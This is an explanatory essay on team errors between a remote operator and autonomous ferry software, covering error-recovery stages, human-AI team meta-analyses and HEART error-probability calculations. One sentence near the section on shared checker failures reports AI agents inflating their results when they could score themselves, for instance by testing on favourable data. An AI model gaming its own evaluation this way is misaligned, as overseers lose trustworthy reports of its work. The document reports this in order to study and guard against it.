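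An individual error involves only one person, while a shared error involves several team members, whether or not they have talked to each other. In *Collective Failure*, Bell and Kozlowski similarly distinguish between individual and collective origins, and argue that the distinction matters because it affects how errors spread through a team.

Both individual and shared errors can be independent or dependent. An error is independent if the information available was essentially correct, and dependent if some of it was wrong, unsuitable or missing. Human reliability analysis uses the term "dependence" differently, to describe a relationship between failures.

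Recovery can break down at three points:

- **Failure to detect.** The others could have noticed the error but did not.
- **Failure to indicate.** Someone noticed but did not point it out.
- **Failure to correct.** Someone pointed it out, but the person who made the error did not change course.

*A human error* (Bove, 2002), a thesis on air traffic control, describes a Swedish controller who meant to clear an aircraft to flight level 260 (about 26,000 feet) but said 270. The pilot read back 270, as the rules require. This gave the controller and a colleague at the same position an opportunity to detect the error, but neither noticed it.

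In a British case, a controller told the pilot of a Boeing 767 at flight level 280 to "maintain" 310, and the pilot climbed towards another aircraft. A colleague saw the climb on radar and spoke up. The controller, who had just talked to the pilot, replied that the aircraft was not on her frequency. She acted only after this colleague and a more senior one had tried several times to alert her, so the team detected and pointed out the error but nearly failed to correct it.

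Bove finds the three stages easy to understand but notes that they describe only failed recoveries, so they don't show what makes a recovery succeed. They also rest on the assumption that whoever made the error has to correct it. This is often true in air traffic control, where a controller is not allowed to interfere in a colleague's sector, but on the ferry the operator can take over from the software.

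### The taxonomy with a machine in the team

A machine has no intentions to compare with its actions, so its "error" here means any output that differs from what the task required. With that change, the first half of the taxonomy can be applied to the ferry with little difficulty.

| Who goes wrong | Information was sound (independent) | Information was wrong or missing (dependent) |
|---|---|---|
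| Operator | Sees the second boat clearly but misjudges its speed | Steers by a camera picture that arrives five seconds late |
| Software | Receives a good radar echo from the boat but classes it as a buoy | Plans a route from a chart that omits a new pier |
| Both | Have the right data but leave the current out of their predictions | Rely on a single radar that does not pick up a kayak |

The kayak case is the worst of the six because the missing echo causes the error and also prevents the team from catching it. Someone outside the team, such as a passenger or harbour control, would have to raise the alarm.

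The recovery stages need more rebuilding, since the software may have to catch the operator's errors as well as the other way round.

| Recovery fails because the team does not | Operator errs, software could catch it | Software errs, operator could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The software has no record of what the operator meant to do | The operator does not see that a boat on the camera picture has no outline |
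| Point out | The software sounds the same tone for every danger | The operator has no means of marking the missed boat for the software |
| Correct | The operator dismisses the warning, and the software cannot stop the thrusters | The operator takes over too late, or hands back control before the software has registered the boat |

Detecting someone else's error is hard even for people. Bove describes a 1995 experiment in which pilots watched a film of a routine flight and looked for the crew's errors. They found few, mostly rule-based or knowledge-based mistakes, and seldom spotted slips, perhaps because an observer can't see what the person intended. Software has the same difficulty. It can predict that an operator's command will cause a collision, but it cannot detect that the operator meant to turn to starboard if a turn to port looks equally safe. Asking the operator to draw the intended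 route before steering would let the software compare the command with that route, but it would take seconds that the operator may not have.

To point out an error, the machine has to tell the operator which action is wrong and why, while there is still time to change it. "Reversing towards kayak, 15 metres" gives the operator this information, unlike a general alarm. The machine also needs to persist, as the British controller's colleagues did. For example, it could repeat the warning in another form, then alert a supervisor if the operator neither changes course nor gives a reason.

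It is harder to decide whether the machine should also stop the thrusters. Stopping them would save the kayak, but a false echo could then block a correct manoeuvre. The designer has to judge which is more likely and which is worse, and the operator has to know the answer before the shift starts.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) adapts ideas from research on human teams, whose members monitor each other's performance and provide back-up. A machine could check whether the operator is "functional", give feedback that restores situation awareness, or take on some of the work. These functions are useful, but a machine that checks only the operator's condition could miss a bad manoeuvre by an alert operator.

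When the operator takes over after a software error, they skip the stage of pointing the error out, so the software's picture of the harbour stays wrong. A function for marking a missed boat on the screen would let the operator correct that picture as well.

### Failures that belong to no single member

Some failures don't begin with one member's error at all. Each member does something reasonable, and the combination is dangerous.

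Unclear authority is a familiar problem in human crews. On the ferry, it might arise if the operator nudges the joystick during an avoidance manoeuvre and nobody has settled whether this cancels the manoeuvre or adjusts it. *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) describes a complication that machines add in nuclear plants, where designers can give automation the authority to act but people always keep the responsibility. The ferry operator may therefore have to answer for a turn that the software chose.

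People also rely on each other to check. Joe and colleagues mention social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group, and crews that skip checks of each other's work. The software's designers and the ferry company can leave a similar gap in checking. Suppose the designers accept a few missed boats because an operator is watching, and the company gives that operator three ferries because the software misses so few. Each decision relies on a safeguard that the other has weakened. This form of the problem is at least partly new, because it exists before anyone starts a shift and observing the operator will not reveal it.

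Contradictory goals are also an old problem. The operator may want to wait for a group of kayaks while the software is set to make up lost time, so the ferry moves forward again whenever the operator switches back to automatic. Two people in this disagreement could ask each other why, but Joe and colleagues note that automation often does not communicate its intent. The operator then has to infer the software's goal from the ferry's movements.

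Handovers cause trouble in human crews, but they can also help. A 1982 study of anaesthetists that Bove reviews found that relief during an operation did good more often than harm, partly because the newcomer discovered errors. A fresh operator at the start of a shift might do the same for the ferry. An operator who takes over from the software in an emergency has much less chance of doing so, because they see the boats' positions but not what the software was unsure about, and they have no time to ask. According to Joe and colleagues, team members tend to think that knowing the state of the plant is enough to know what their teammates are doing. Similarly, an operator can know where every boat is and still not know what the ferry will do next.

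Failures caused by several machines interacting are the least familiar of these. An autonomous ferry and an autonomous workboat may both stop to let the other pass, both start after ten seconds and both stop again. Two helmsmen in the same position could use the radio to agree who goes first. The problem is more likely if both boats run the same software, because they will tend to respond in the same way. Testing each boat separately would not expose it, and an operator watching only the ferry would see it behave correctly each time.

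In hospitals and control rooms, two emergencies sometimes need the same person at once. Remote supervision makes such conflicts a routine part of the design. Suppose one operator supervises three ferries, and each needs the operator 1% of the time, at unrelated moments. Two or more will then need the operator at once about 0.03% of the time, or 54 minutes in a year of 3,000 operating hours. But fog affects all three ferries together. If each needs the operator 20% of the time in fog, the overlap rises to about 10% of the time in fog. A yearly average does not show this increase, so the analyst should calculate the overlap separately for the worst conditions.

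### A framework for finding failures at the design stage

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) proposes a way to look for such failures before anyone builds the system. "Left shifting" means moving work earlier in a project.

The framework builds on a 2022 model by LaMonica and others called OODA². OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle in which someone gathers information, makes sense of it, chooses and acts. In OODA², the person and the machine each have a cycle, possibly running at very different speeds, and they exchange information. The analyst proceeds in five steps:

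1. Draw the activities of person and machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses from one lane to the other. Each one ends at an "observe" activity of the receiver.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each arrow.
4. Rewrite the relevant ones for the system in question.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two "lenses". One asks whether the person intends to use the machine's output as its designer intended, with misuse, disuse and abuse as the ways of departing from this. The other examines the machine's behaviour through six properties:

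- **Accuracy:** how likely an acceptable response is.
- **Bias:** whether the unacceptable responses follow a pattern.
- **Variability:** whether the same input always gets the same response.
- **Stability:** how much the output changes after a small change in the input.
- **Uncertainty:** how the system handles doubtful inputs and reports its own confidence.
- **Robustness:** whether performance declines gradually near or just beyond the conditions it was designed for.

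On the ferry, one arrow represents the software's assessment of a boat being sent to the operator's screen. If the label flickers between "crossing" and "overtaking" as the boat turns by a degree or two, the assessment is unstable. Tracing this forward shows that the operator may stop reading the labels, or may act on whichever one is showing at the time.

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the framework on an invented airport where an AI system recommends a landing order to a controller. One failure is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may ignore the system (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse). They trace the failure back to two possible causes: data at the edge of the design conditions, and a landing order that changes when the input changes slightly.

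That example is the only test so far. It shows that the steps can produce sensible entries, but not that they find failures other methods miss or that two analysts would get similar results. Larwood and colleagues concentrate on steps 2 to 4 and offer no fixed method for tracing. The failures they write out all pass from machine to human, so the example does little to show how software might catch an operator's error. The framework also covers only one person and one machine, so it leaves out the ferry and the workboat.

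An analyst who has already done the H-SIA task analysis can skip the first two steps, because its interface tasks mark the same crossings. The six questions about machine behaviour are still a useful addition. They take little effort to ask, and an analyst who simply negates each task will not find the flickering label.

### Do mixed teams catch more errors?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that human-AI combinations did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of their two members working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). A pair should do better than either member alone if the two make different errors and catch each other's.

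*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the average, drawn from 370 results in 106 experiments, combines gains and losses. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the combination of person and AI did better when the person was the stronger (+0.46) and worse when the AI was (−0.54). It still beat people working alone by 0.64. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains, and that the studies from 2022–23 taken alone showed no overall effect.

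An example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) shows that adding a person to an AI can reduce accuracy. The AI alone was right in 73% of cases, the person alone in 55% and the pair in 69%. In a hundred cases, the AI alone would make 27 errors and the pair 31. If the person started from the AI's answers, they might have corrected 8 wrong ones and changed 12 right ones to wrong ones. Counting only the corrections would make the pair look better than it was.

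Newer evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Results varied widely between experiments. Comparing a pair with whichever member did better also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is, because which member does better is partly luck.

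Pairs of people and AI did better when they divided the work. This fits the idea that an operator should step in only where people outperform the software, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their comparisons of conditions do not establish causes.

These experiments measure overall performance, mostly on tasks unlike a takeover, so a ferry company can't use them to estimate how many silent failures its operators would catch. They do suggest that a company should count the collisions its operators cause by intervening as well as those they prevent.

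Records of real teamwork can show how teams recover from errors. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist directed several software agents that ran an X-ray instrument, analysed the data and chose the next measurement. The agents were built on Claude Code and worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions. Every message went into a log. For each correction, an audit then looked for the wrong claim, the message in which someone first caught it and the message that reported the fix. This sequence is close to Sasou and Reason's stages.

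Between 59 and 68% of corrections involved more than one participant, though the participants could all be software agents. The figure excludes errors that everybody missed, because a log of corrections contains only errors that were caught.

### When both checkers fail on the same cases

Suppose that over many years 1,000 boats approach on a collision course and the software fails to detect 20 of them. An operator who watched for all 1,000 without help would miss 100, or 10%. If the operator's misses are unrelated to the software's, the operator will also miss about 10% of the software's 20, so only about 2 boats will go undetected.

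But the 20 boats that the software misses are unlikely to be typical. They may be low, dark kayaks at dusk, which the operator sees through the same camera as the software. The operator might miss 15 of them and still miss only 10% of boats overall. The operator would then catch 5 of the 20, when the analyst expected 18. The analyst therefore needs to know how operators perform on the cases that the software misses, rather than on average, and can find out by replaying those cases in a simulator.

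A second machine used to check the first may make similar errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their automated analysis with a model from a different family, but cautioned that even models from different families may make similar errors. Luthra and colleagues used a Claude model to audit agents built on Claude Code, so they compared its judgements with those of people and of two OpenAI models.

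A checker is more useful when it has different information from whoever it is checking. Luthra and colleagues describe work by Zhong and others in which AI agents inflated their results when they could score themselves, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data. The remedy was a separate agent that scored the results on held-back data. For the ferry, a thermal camera on the pier would probably detect more of the missed kayaks than a second operator looking at the same dark picture.

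### Adding team errors to an existing list

An analyst can extend an existing list of operator errors as follows. The example throughout is the entry "operator takes over and reverses into the path of the second boat".

1. **Add the machine's errors.** Write down what the software could get wrong at each interface task, using the six questions about machine behaviour.
2. **Record the information behind each error.** Note whether it was sound, and who or what supplied it. The operator may have reversed because the stern camera picture was late, in which case the remedy lies with the video link.
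3. **Name everyone and everything that could catch the error, and the time available.** For the reversing ferry, these might be the collision software, for four seconds, and a colleague at the next desk, if there is one. Write "none" where nobody could.
4. **Add the three recovery failures for each of them.** The software does not predict the collision, predicts it but gives only a general alarm, or gives a clear warning that the operator overrides. Leave out stages that cannot occur.
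5. **Mark shared weaknesses.** If the software and the operator both depend on the stern camera, do not treat them as independent checks. Adapting HEART to supervision requires an adjustment for this.
6. **Look for failures without a single owner.** At each takeover, ask who has authority, who assumes that someone else has checked, which goals could conflict, what the receiver does not know, which other machines will react, and where else the operator might be needed.
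7. **Cut the list.** Merge entries with the same cause and remedy, and keep the serious ones that have no dependable means of recovery.
8. **Plant the remaining errors in a simulator.** Record separately whether the team detects each one, points it out and corrects it.

Bove counts a failure to catch an error both as part of the recovery and as a separate error, which is sensible for a list because each error may need its own remedy. In a calculation, however, the probability of a miss should be calculated per operator error, not per crossing, because a colleague can miss the reversing error only after the operator has made it. If operators reverse wrongly in 1 of 100 takeovers and a colleague misses half of those errors, the error goes uncorrected in 1 of 200 takeovers. Adding the two probabilities would wrongly give 51%.

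## Estimating an error probability with HEART

An analyst can act on most entries in a list of errors without knowing how probable they are. If the takeover button is inside a menu, the ferry company should move it, whether operators fail to find it once in fifty takeovers or once in five thousand. The company needs a probability when it has to combine human errors with equipment failures in one estimate of collision risk, or when it can afford only one of several remedies.

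Even people who developed the methods are often wary of the probabilities they produce. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023), written for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, reports interviews with eight developers and researchers. Many preferred to use the methods to understand a task, and to calculate a probability only when a wider risk assessment needs one. One thought it "not sensible to talk about error probability".

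A rough estimate is enough to make a decision if every value in its range leads to the same choice. Suppose the ferry needs 40 takeovers a year and the company will accept one failed takeover in ten years. That is one failure in 400 takeovers, so the human error probability (HEP) must be no higher than 0.0025. An estimate of 0.01 to 0.2 is a poor forecast, but the company can still use it to reject the design because the whole range is above that limit.

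### Five methods compared for remote ships

*Review of human error assessment methods* (de Abreu, Martins and colleagues, 2023) compared five general human reliability methods at a time when none existed for remotely controlled ships. TESEO is an Italian technique from 1980. THERP (1983) and SPAR-H (2004) come from the US nuclear industry, and CREAM (1998) is an attempt to base estimates on a model of human thinking. Jerry Williams developed HEART and outlined it in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board.

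The comparison covered four problems that operators ashore are likely to have: too much information, poor situation awareness, loss of skill and boredom.

| Method | How it produces an HEP | Information overload | Situation awareness | Skill loss | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TESEO | Multiplies five factors, such as type of activity and available time | Not found | Not found | Indirect | Not found |
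| THERP | Splits a task into small steps and takes their error probabilities from a handbook | Discussed without numbers | Discussed without numbers | Discussed without numbers | Discussed without numbers |
| HEART | Multiplies a base probability by factors for adverse conditions | Number | Number for part of it | Number | Number |
| CREAM | Chooses among 13 cognitive failures and adjusts for nine working conditions | Number | Not found | Indirect number | Not found |
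| SPAR-H | Starts at 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action and adjusts for eight factors | Indirect number | Not found | Indirect number | Not found |

HEART was the only method that treated all four problems numerically, at least in part, and de Abreu and colleagues suggest it as a starting point for a maritime method. But some of its entries fit the problems poorly. For situation awareness, de Abreu and colleagues found only HEART's condition for misjudging risk, which doesn't cover an operator who never sees the boat. They matched skill loss to "unfamiliarity", but an operator may know a situation well and still have lost the skill to berth by hand.

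According to Bell and Holroyd's (2009) *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a survey for the UK Health and Safety Executive, HEART is also quick and easy for engineers to understand, whereas THERP can require one to two weeks of training. But THERP has an advantage for sequences of actions because it models the dependence between them. For example, an operator who has misread an alert is more likely to choose the wrong manoeuvre afterwards, and HEART has no rule for this.

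De Abreu and colleagues used only traditional methods, which they say can be hard to trace and reproduce. They left two newer methods, IDHEAS and Phoenix, for later study. Phoenix follows an error through a model of how a crew takes in information, decides and acts. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to represent conditions that influence each other.

IDHEAS is a general framework from which the NRC builds methods for particular uses. The version for analysing events includes NRC software and worksheets for documenting each human action and its context. The NRC has also compiled the error data it is based on, including data on how one task affects the next and how people recover from errors. This makes it easier for an analyst to see where a number came from.

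IDHEAS also calculates the error probability differently from HEART. Three factors (information, task complexity and familiarity with the scenario) each supply an error probability directly. Up to 17 other factors then raise the result, and their effects are added rather than multiplied. Baweja and colleagues found no such division of factors in the older methods. When they tested the formula on simulated combinations of conditions, between about 1% and nearly 50% of the combinations gave probabilities above 1, depending on the type of cognitive failure. IDHEAS is better documented than HEART, but an analyst would have to adapt either method for a ferry.

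### How the calculation works

HEART starts from the idea that each type of task has a typical error probability under perfect conditions, and that real conditions make errors more likely. The analyst works through five steps:

1. Describe the task, usually with a hierarchical task analysis.
2. Choose the generic task type that fits best. This is one of nine standard descriptions, each with a base error probability.
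3. Choose the error-producing conditions (EPCs) that apply. Each has a maximum multiplier, which is the most it should raise the error probability.
4. Judge how strongly each condition applies, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). HEART's name for this number is the assessed proportion of affect.
5. Calculate the HEP.

For a base probability B, and for conditions with maximum multipliers M₁, M₂ and so on and proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

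HEP = B × [(M₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

Subtracting 1 and adding it back ensures that when a condition is absent (p = 0), the bracket equals 1 and leaves the probability unchanged. When p is 1, the bracket equals the full multiplier.

In the standard example, from Bell and Holroyd, an operator follows a procedure to return a system to its original state. The base probability of error for this task is 0.003. The operator is somewhat inexperienced, has to use a technique that is the opposite of a familiar one, and underestimates the risk.

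| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | (6 − 1) × 1.0 + 1 = 6.0 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | (4 − 1) × 0.8 + 1 = 3.4 |

The HEP is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4, or about 0.11. The best remedy is to remove the need for an opposite technique, which would divide the HEP by six, to about 0.018. Making the operator fully experienced would only lower it to 0.06.

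### The task types and conditions

The task types below have their original base probabilities, and the ferry examples are illustrations.

| Type | Task | Base probability | Possible example on the ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | A trainee alone at the desk reacts to an unknown alarm |
| B | Change or restore a system's state in one attempt, without procedures or supervision | 0.26 | Restarting the navigation software from memory |
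| C | Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 | Finding a way between two approaching boats |
| D | Fairly simple, done quickly or with little attention | 0.09 | Reading an alert while on the telephone |
| E | Routine, well practised and quick, needing little skill | 0.02 | Switching to another camera |
| F | Change or restore a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | Taking control with a checklist |
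| G | Completely familiar and frequent, done by expert, motivated people with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | Confirming a routine departure |
| H | Respond to a system command, with an automated aid that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 | Stopping when the software correctly reports an overheating motor |
| M | None of the above | 0.03 | |

Analysts should check such tables against more than one source. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the full original lists but gives a lower limit for type E that is higher than its base value. *A practical application of the Hierarchical Task Analysis (HTA)* (Navas de Maya, Komianos and colleagues, 2022) gives type G as 0.00004, a tenth of the original figure.

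Some values have also changed on purpose. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, searched some 25,000 papers and other sources for error data on each condition. Only 180 papers met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, raised the multipliers of the other six and added two new conditions. The next table includes these changes, with condition numbers in brackets.

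| Maximum multiplier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 17 | Unfamiliar situation, rare or new but possibly important (1) |
| 11 | Too little time to detect and correct errors (2) |
| 10 | Signals hard to tell from noise (3) |
| 9 | Information or safety features too easy to suppress (4) |
| 8 | Spatial or functional information in a form that is hard to take in (5); operator and designer picture the system differently (6); no obvious way to reverse an action (7) |
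| 6 | Too much information at once (8); need to unlearn a technique and apply its opposite (9) |
| 5.5 | Need to carry knowledge from one task to another without loss (10) |
| 5 | Ambiguous performance standards (11) |
| 4 | Misjudged risk (12); poor feedback (13); no prompt confirmation that an action has worked (14); distraction or interruption (new) |
| 3 | Inexperience (15); poor information from procedures or people (16); little independent checking (17); inconsistent displays or procedures (32, formerly 1.2) |
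| 2.5 | Conflict between immediate and long-term aims (18); no second source to check information against (19) |
| 2.4 | Time of day, from the best hour to the worst (new) |
| 2 | Education unsuited to the task (20); incentive to use more dangerous procedures (21); high emotional stress (29, formerly 1.3); hostile environment (33, formerly 1.15) |
| 1.8 | Little chance to exercise mind and body outside the job (22) |
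| 1.6 | Noticeably unreliable instruments (23); judgements beyond the operator's ability (24); unclear division of responsibility (25) |
| 1.4 | No obvious way to track progress (26); risk of exceeding physical limits (27); task with little meaning (28) |
| 1.2 | Ill health (30); low morale (31); each 24 hours of lost sleep (35, formerly 1.1); each unneeded team member (37, formerly 1.03) |
| 1.16 | Each ten years of age from 25 to 85, for detection and memory tasks (38, formerly 1.02) |
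| 1.1 | Prolonged inactivity or repetitive, undemanding work, for the first half-hour (34), with 1.05 thereafter |
| 1.06 | Other people setting the pace (36) |

The evidence behind the multipliers is uneven. The new figure for unneeded team members relies mainly on one study, in which driving-test candidates failed more often when another person was present. Bell and Williams chose each maximum by looking at how the data clustered and judging the worst case. Williams had also invented the method they were assessing, and his company partly funded the work. They conclude that the order of the conditions is more certain than the size of their effects.

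Bell and Williams left the task types to separate papers. One later version gives type G a base probability of 0.002, five times the original, so an analyst should record which tables a calculation uses. The ferry calculation below uses the original base probability for type F and three multipliers that the 2016 review left unchanged.

### Calculating the ferry takeover

Suppose the ferry has stopped for a motorboat, a second boat is approaching, and the software requests a takeover. The analyst treats the takeover as type F, because the operator follows a checklist to change the ferry from automatic to manual control.

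Three conditions apply: the operator has less time than they need, has seldom dealt with two boats at once, and has been watching quiet crossings since the start of the shift. The proportions in the table are assumptions.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Assumed proportion | Factor | HEP if the company removed this condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | 11 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.014 |
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.017 |
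| Prolonged inactivity | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.063 |

The three factors multiply to 23.1, so the HEP is 0.003 × 23.1, or about 0.069. With 40 takeovers a year, the company should expect almost three failures a year. HEART also gives a range for each base probability. For type F it runs from 0.0008 to 0.007, which puts the HEP between about 0.018 and 0.16. Even the lower figure is seven times the company's limit of 0.0025.

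If an earlier warning reduces the time proportion from 0.4 to 0.1, the time factor falls from 5 to 2 and the HEP falls to about 0.028. That is roughly one failure a year, a large improvement but still well over the limit. HEART has no rule for converting extra seconds into a lower proportion, so the analyst would have to compare takeovers with early and late warnings in a simulator to know whether 0.1 is reasonable.

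### The task type matters more than anything else

A takeover with two boats nearby is also a complex task that needs a high level of understanding and skill. If the analyst chooses type C instead of type F, the same three factors give 0.16 × 23.1, or 3.7, which is impossible as a probability. Other choices give very different results:

| Task type | Reason to choose it | HEP with the same three factors |
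|---|---|---|
| H | The software detects the problem and requests the takeover | 0.0005 |
| F | The operator follows a checklist | 0.069 |
| E | The operator has practised takeovers many times | 0.46 |
| C | The operator has to find a way between two boats | 3.7 |

The ferry would easily meet the company's limit with type H but would fail with any of the others. No adjustment of the proportions changes the HEP nearly as much as the choice of type. Raising the time proportion from 0.4 to 1 would slightly more than double the HEP, whereas the HEP for type F is 150 times that for type H.

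The low error probability for type H applies only if the automated aid interprets the system accurately. In a silent failure the software has not registered the second boat, so this condition is not met when an operator is needed most. An analyst who uses type H for all takeovers because the ferry is mostly automated will calculate an error rate of a few in ten thousand for an event in which the operator gets no command.

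One problem with type C is that a complex task may be difficult partly because it is unfamiliar, and multiplying by 4.2 for unfamiliarity would then count the same difficulty twice. Bell and Holroyd list double counting as a weakness of HEART, along with the lack of guidance on how finely to divide a task. It may make sense to split this task, treating "take control" as type F and "choose a safe manoeuvre" as type C. The estimate of 0.069 would then cover only taking control, and the risk of failing to avoid both boats would be higher.

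HEART's usual answer to a probability above 1 is to cut it to 1. This can hide the benefit of a remedy. With type C, the earlier warning lowers the calculated value from 3.7 to about 1.5. After capping, both are 1, and the warning appears to be useless. SPAR-H has a correction that avoids the problem by multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability:

HEP = (B × F) ÷ [B × (F − 1) + 1]

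Here F is the product of all the factors. For the type C takeover, the corrected probability is 0.81 without the earlier warning and 0.64 with it. The correction keeps the probability between 0 and 1, but type C may still be the wrong choice.

### Why analysts disagree

Choosing a task type can be difficult in practice. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design*, asked eight experienced nurses to assess the risk of error in giving intravenous drugs to newborn babies. The nurses imagined a shift with eight patients in their care. Some thought the task was complex (type C), but the groups finally agreed on type G, "completely familiar". If the version of HEART used in the study keeps the original base probability for type C, that probability is 80 times the one for type G.

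The nurses also compared the existing drug labels, which looked alike, with a clearer design. They could describe the fault in the old labels in two ways, and the choice made a large difference.

| Condition used for the labels | HEP with old labels | HEP with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Users and designers picture the system differently (maximum 8) | 1.33, capped at 1 | 0.51 |
| Inconsistent displays (maximum 3) | 0.57 | 0.32 |

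Both calculations give a lower error probability for the new labels. But the figures are hard to believe as forecasts, because they imply that nurses on an ordinary afternoon shift would get roughly a third to a half of these infusions wrong even with the better labels. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues note that their assessment of an imagined scenario cannot predict real error rates. The comparison between labels is more reliable than the probabilities, since the doubtful base value is the same for both. However, the comparison is based on the nurses' opinions of the labels, not on errors they made while using them.

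The proportions also vary between people. For the new labels, individual ratings of inconsistency ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Aghaei and colleagues, who assessed the work of switching off power lines for maintenance, regard judging these proportions as HEART's main source of uncertainty. They ask experts how confident they are in each rating and give more weight to the confident ratings. Other researchers have used similar mathematics for this. These methods can combine opinions more carefully, but confident experts can still be wrong, and the methods don't help if the experts have chosen the wrong task type.

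Some analysts skip the conditions and take each HEP straight from the task type, as Navas de Maya and colleagues did when they studied how crews respond to a fire on a passenger ship. Their six most likely errors therefore all have a probability of 0.16. This is a reasonable first screening, but the ship's operator can't use it to tell which of the six to deal with first, or how much a remedy such as a better communication system would help.

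### Inactivity barely changes the result

In the ferry calculation, hours of uneventful watching raise the HEP by only a tenth, so keeping the operator fully active would lower it only from 0.069 to 0.063. Even if the analyst applies the further 1.05 again for every hour after the first half-hour, the factor for an eight-hour shift is only about 1.6. Time of day can have a greater effect, with a factor of up to 2.4 between the best hour, around 4 p.m., and the worst, around 3 a.m.

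The analyst could also add the condition for a task with little meaning, which has a maximum multiplier of 1.4. Bell and Williams give approximately this figure for boredom, compared with 11 for time pressure. They acknowledge that this condition needs research because technology is making some jobs more boring. The monitoring experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that inactivity matters so little to someone whose whole job is to watch, but they don't supply a better multiplier.

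How Bell and Williams selected their evidence may contribute to the problem. They included only studies that counted errors and excluded those that measured reaction times, because converting slow reactions into errors would have required further assumptions. This is sensible for a general database, but on the ferry a takeover that comes ten seconds late is an error, and inactivity may cause much of its harm by slowing people down.

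The low multiplier could also lead a company to choose the wrong remedy. The company might spend its whole budget on earlier warnings because HEART shows almost no benefit from changing the operator's job. Until HEART has a better figure for supervision, analysts will need other evidence to justify giving the operator useful work.

### Do the conditions really multiply?

HEART assumes that the conditions act independently and multiplies their effects. If each condition instead added its own increase, time would add 4 times the base probability, unfamiliarity 3.2 times and inactivity 0.1 times. The total factor would be 1 + 4 + 3.2 + 0.1 = 8.3, giving an HEP of about 0.025 instead of 0.069.

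Experimental evidence mostly supports adding the effects of different conditions rather than multiplying them. Baweja and colleagues reviewed research on combinations such as heat and noise, and found very few cases in which two conditions together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Most studies covered only one or two conditions, though, so they provide little evidence about three or four together. The developers Baweja and colleagues interviewed generally described multiplication as a historical convention. One, who had worked on a nuclear version of HEART, defended it, saying that some data showed more than additive effects and that multiplying gives cautious estimates.

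HEART's developer said he treated conditions as independent because there was no evidence that their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. That is a reason to add the effects, but HEART multiplies them, which makes the combined effect in the ferry example almost three times as large. He also said that the method was meant to be simple, and that finding the most influential conditions matters more than precise numbers. This is a stronger defence, because time and unfamiliarity are the main problems on the ferry whether the effects are added or multiplied.

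The HEP could also be too low because the calculation assumes that time shortage and unfamiliarity occur independently. A proportion of 0.4 for time shortage might mean that every takeover is somewhat rushed, or that 40% are extremely rushed and the rest are not rushed at all. The average time factor is 5 in both cases. Suppose that 20% of takeovers involve a completely unfamiliar situation. If rushed and unfamiliar takeovers occur independently, the average combined factor is 5 × 4.2 = 21, as in the original calculation.

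On the ferry they probably occur together, because an unusual situation takes longer to understand and the software may request help later. If every unfamiliar takeover is also a rushed one, the average becomes:

0.2 × (11 × 17) + 0.2 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 40.2

Including the factor for inactivity raises the HEP from 0.069 to about 0.13. An analyst can avoid this error by calculating separate HEPs for rushed, unfamiliar takeovers and for ordinary ones, then weighting each HEP by how often that kind of takeover occurs.

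### How accurate are the estimates?

HEART is one of the few human reliability methods that researchers have tested against known error rates. In the main study, which Barry Kirwan and colleagues published in 1997, thirty practitioners each estimated the HEPs of thirty tasks. Only Kirwan's team knew the true values. Ten practitioners used HEART, ten THERP and ten JHEDI, a quick screening method from the nuclear industry.

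Bell and Holroyd report that estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and that no method clearly outperformed the others. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues add that the correlation was significant for 23 of the 30 individual practitioners. Precision, the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, averaged 72%, and the best result with HEART was about 77%.

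These results support using HEART to separate likely errors from unlikely ones. They give less reason to trust any single estimate, because more than a quarter were wrong by a factor of more than ten. Kirwan's team also concluded that practitioners needed to use all three methods more consistently. Estimates can correlate well across thirty tasks and still disagree seriously on one of them, which matters to the ferry company because it has only one takeover to assess.

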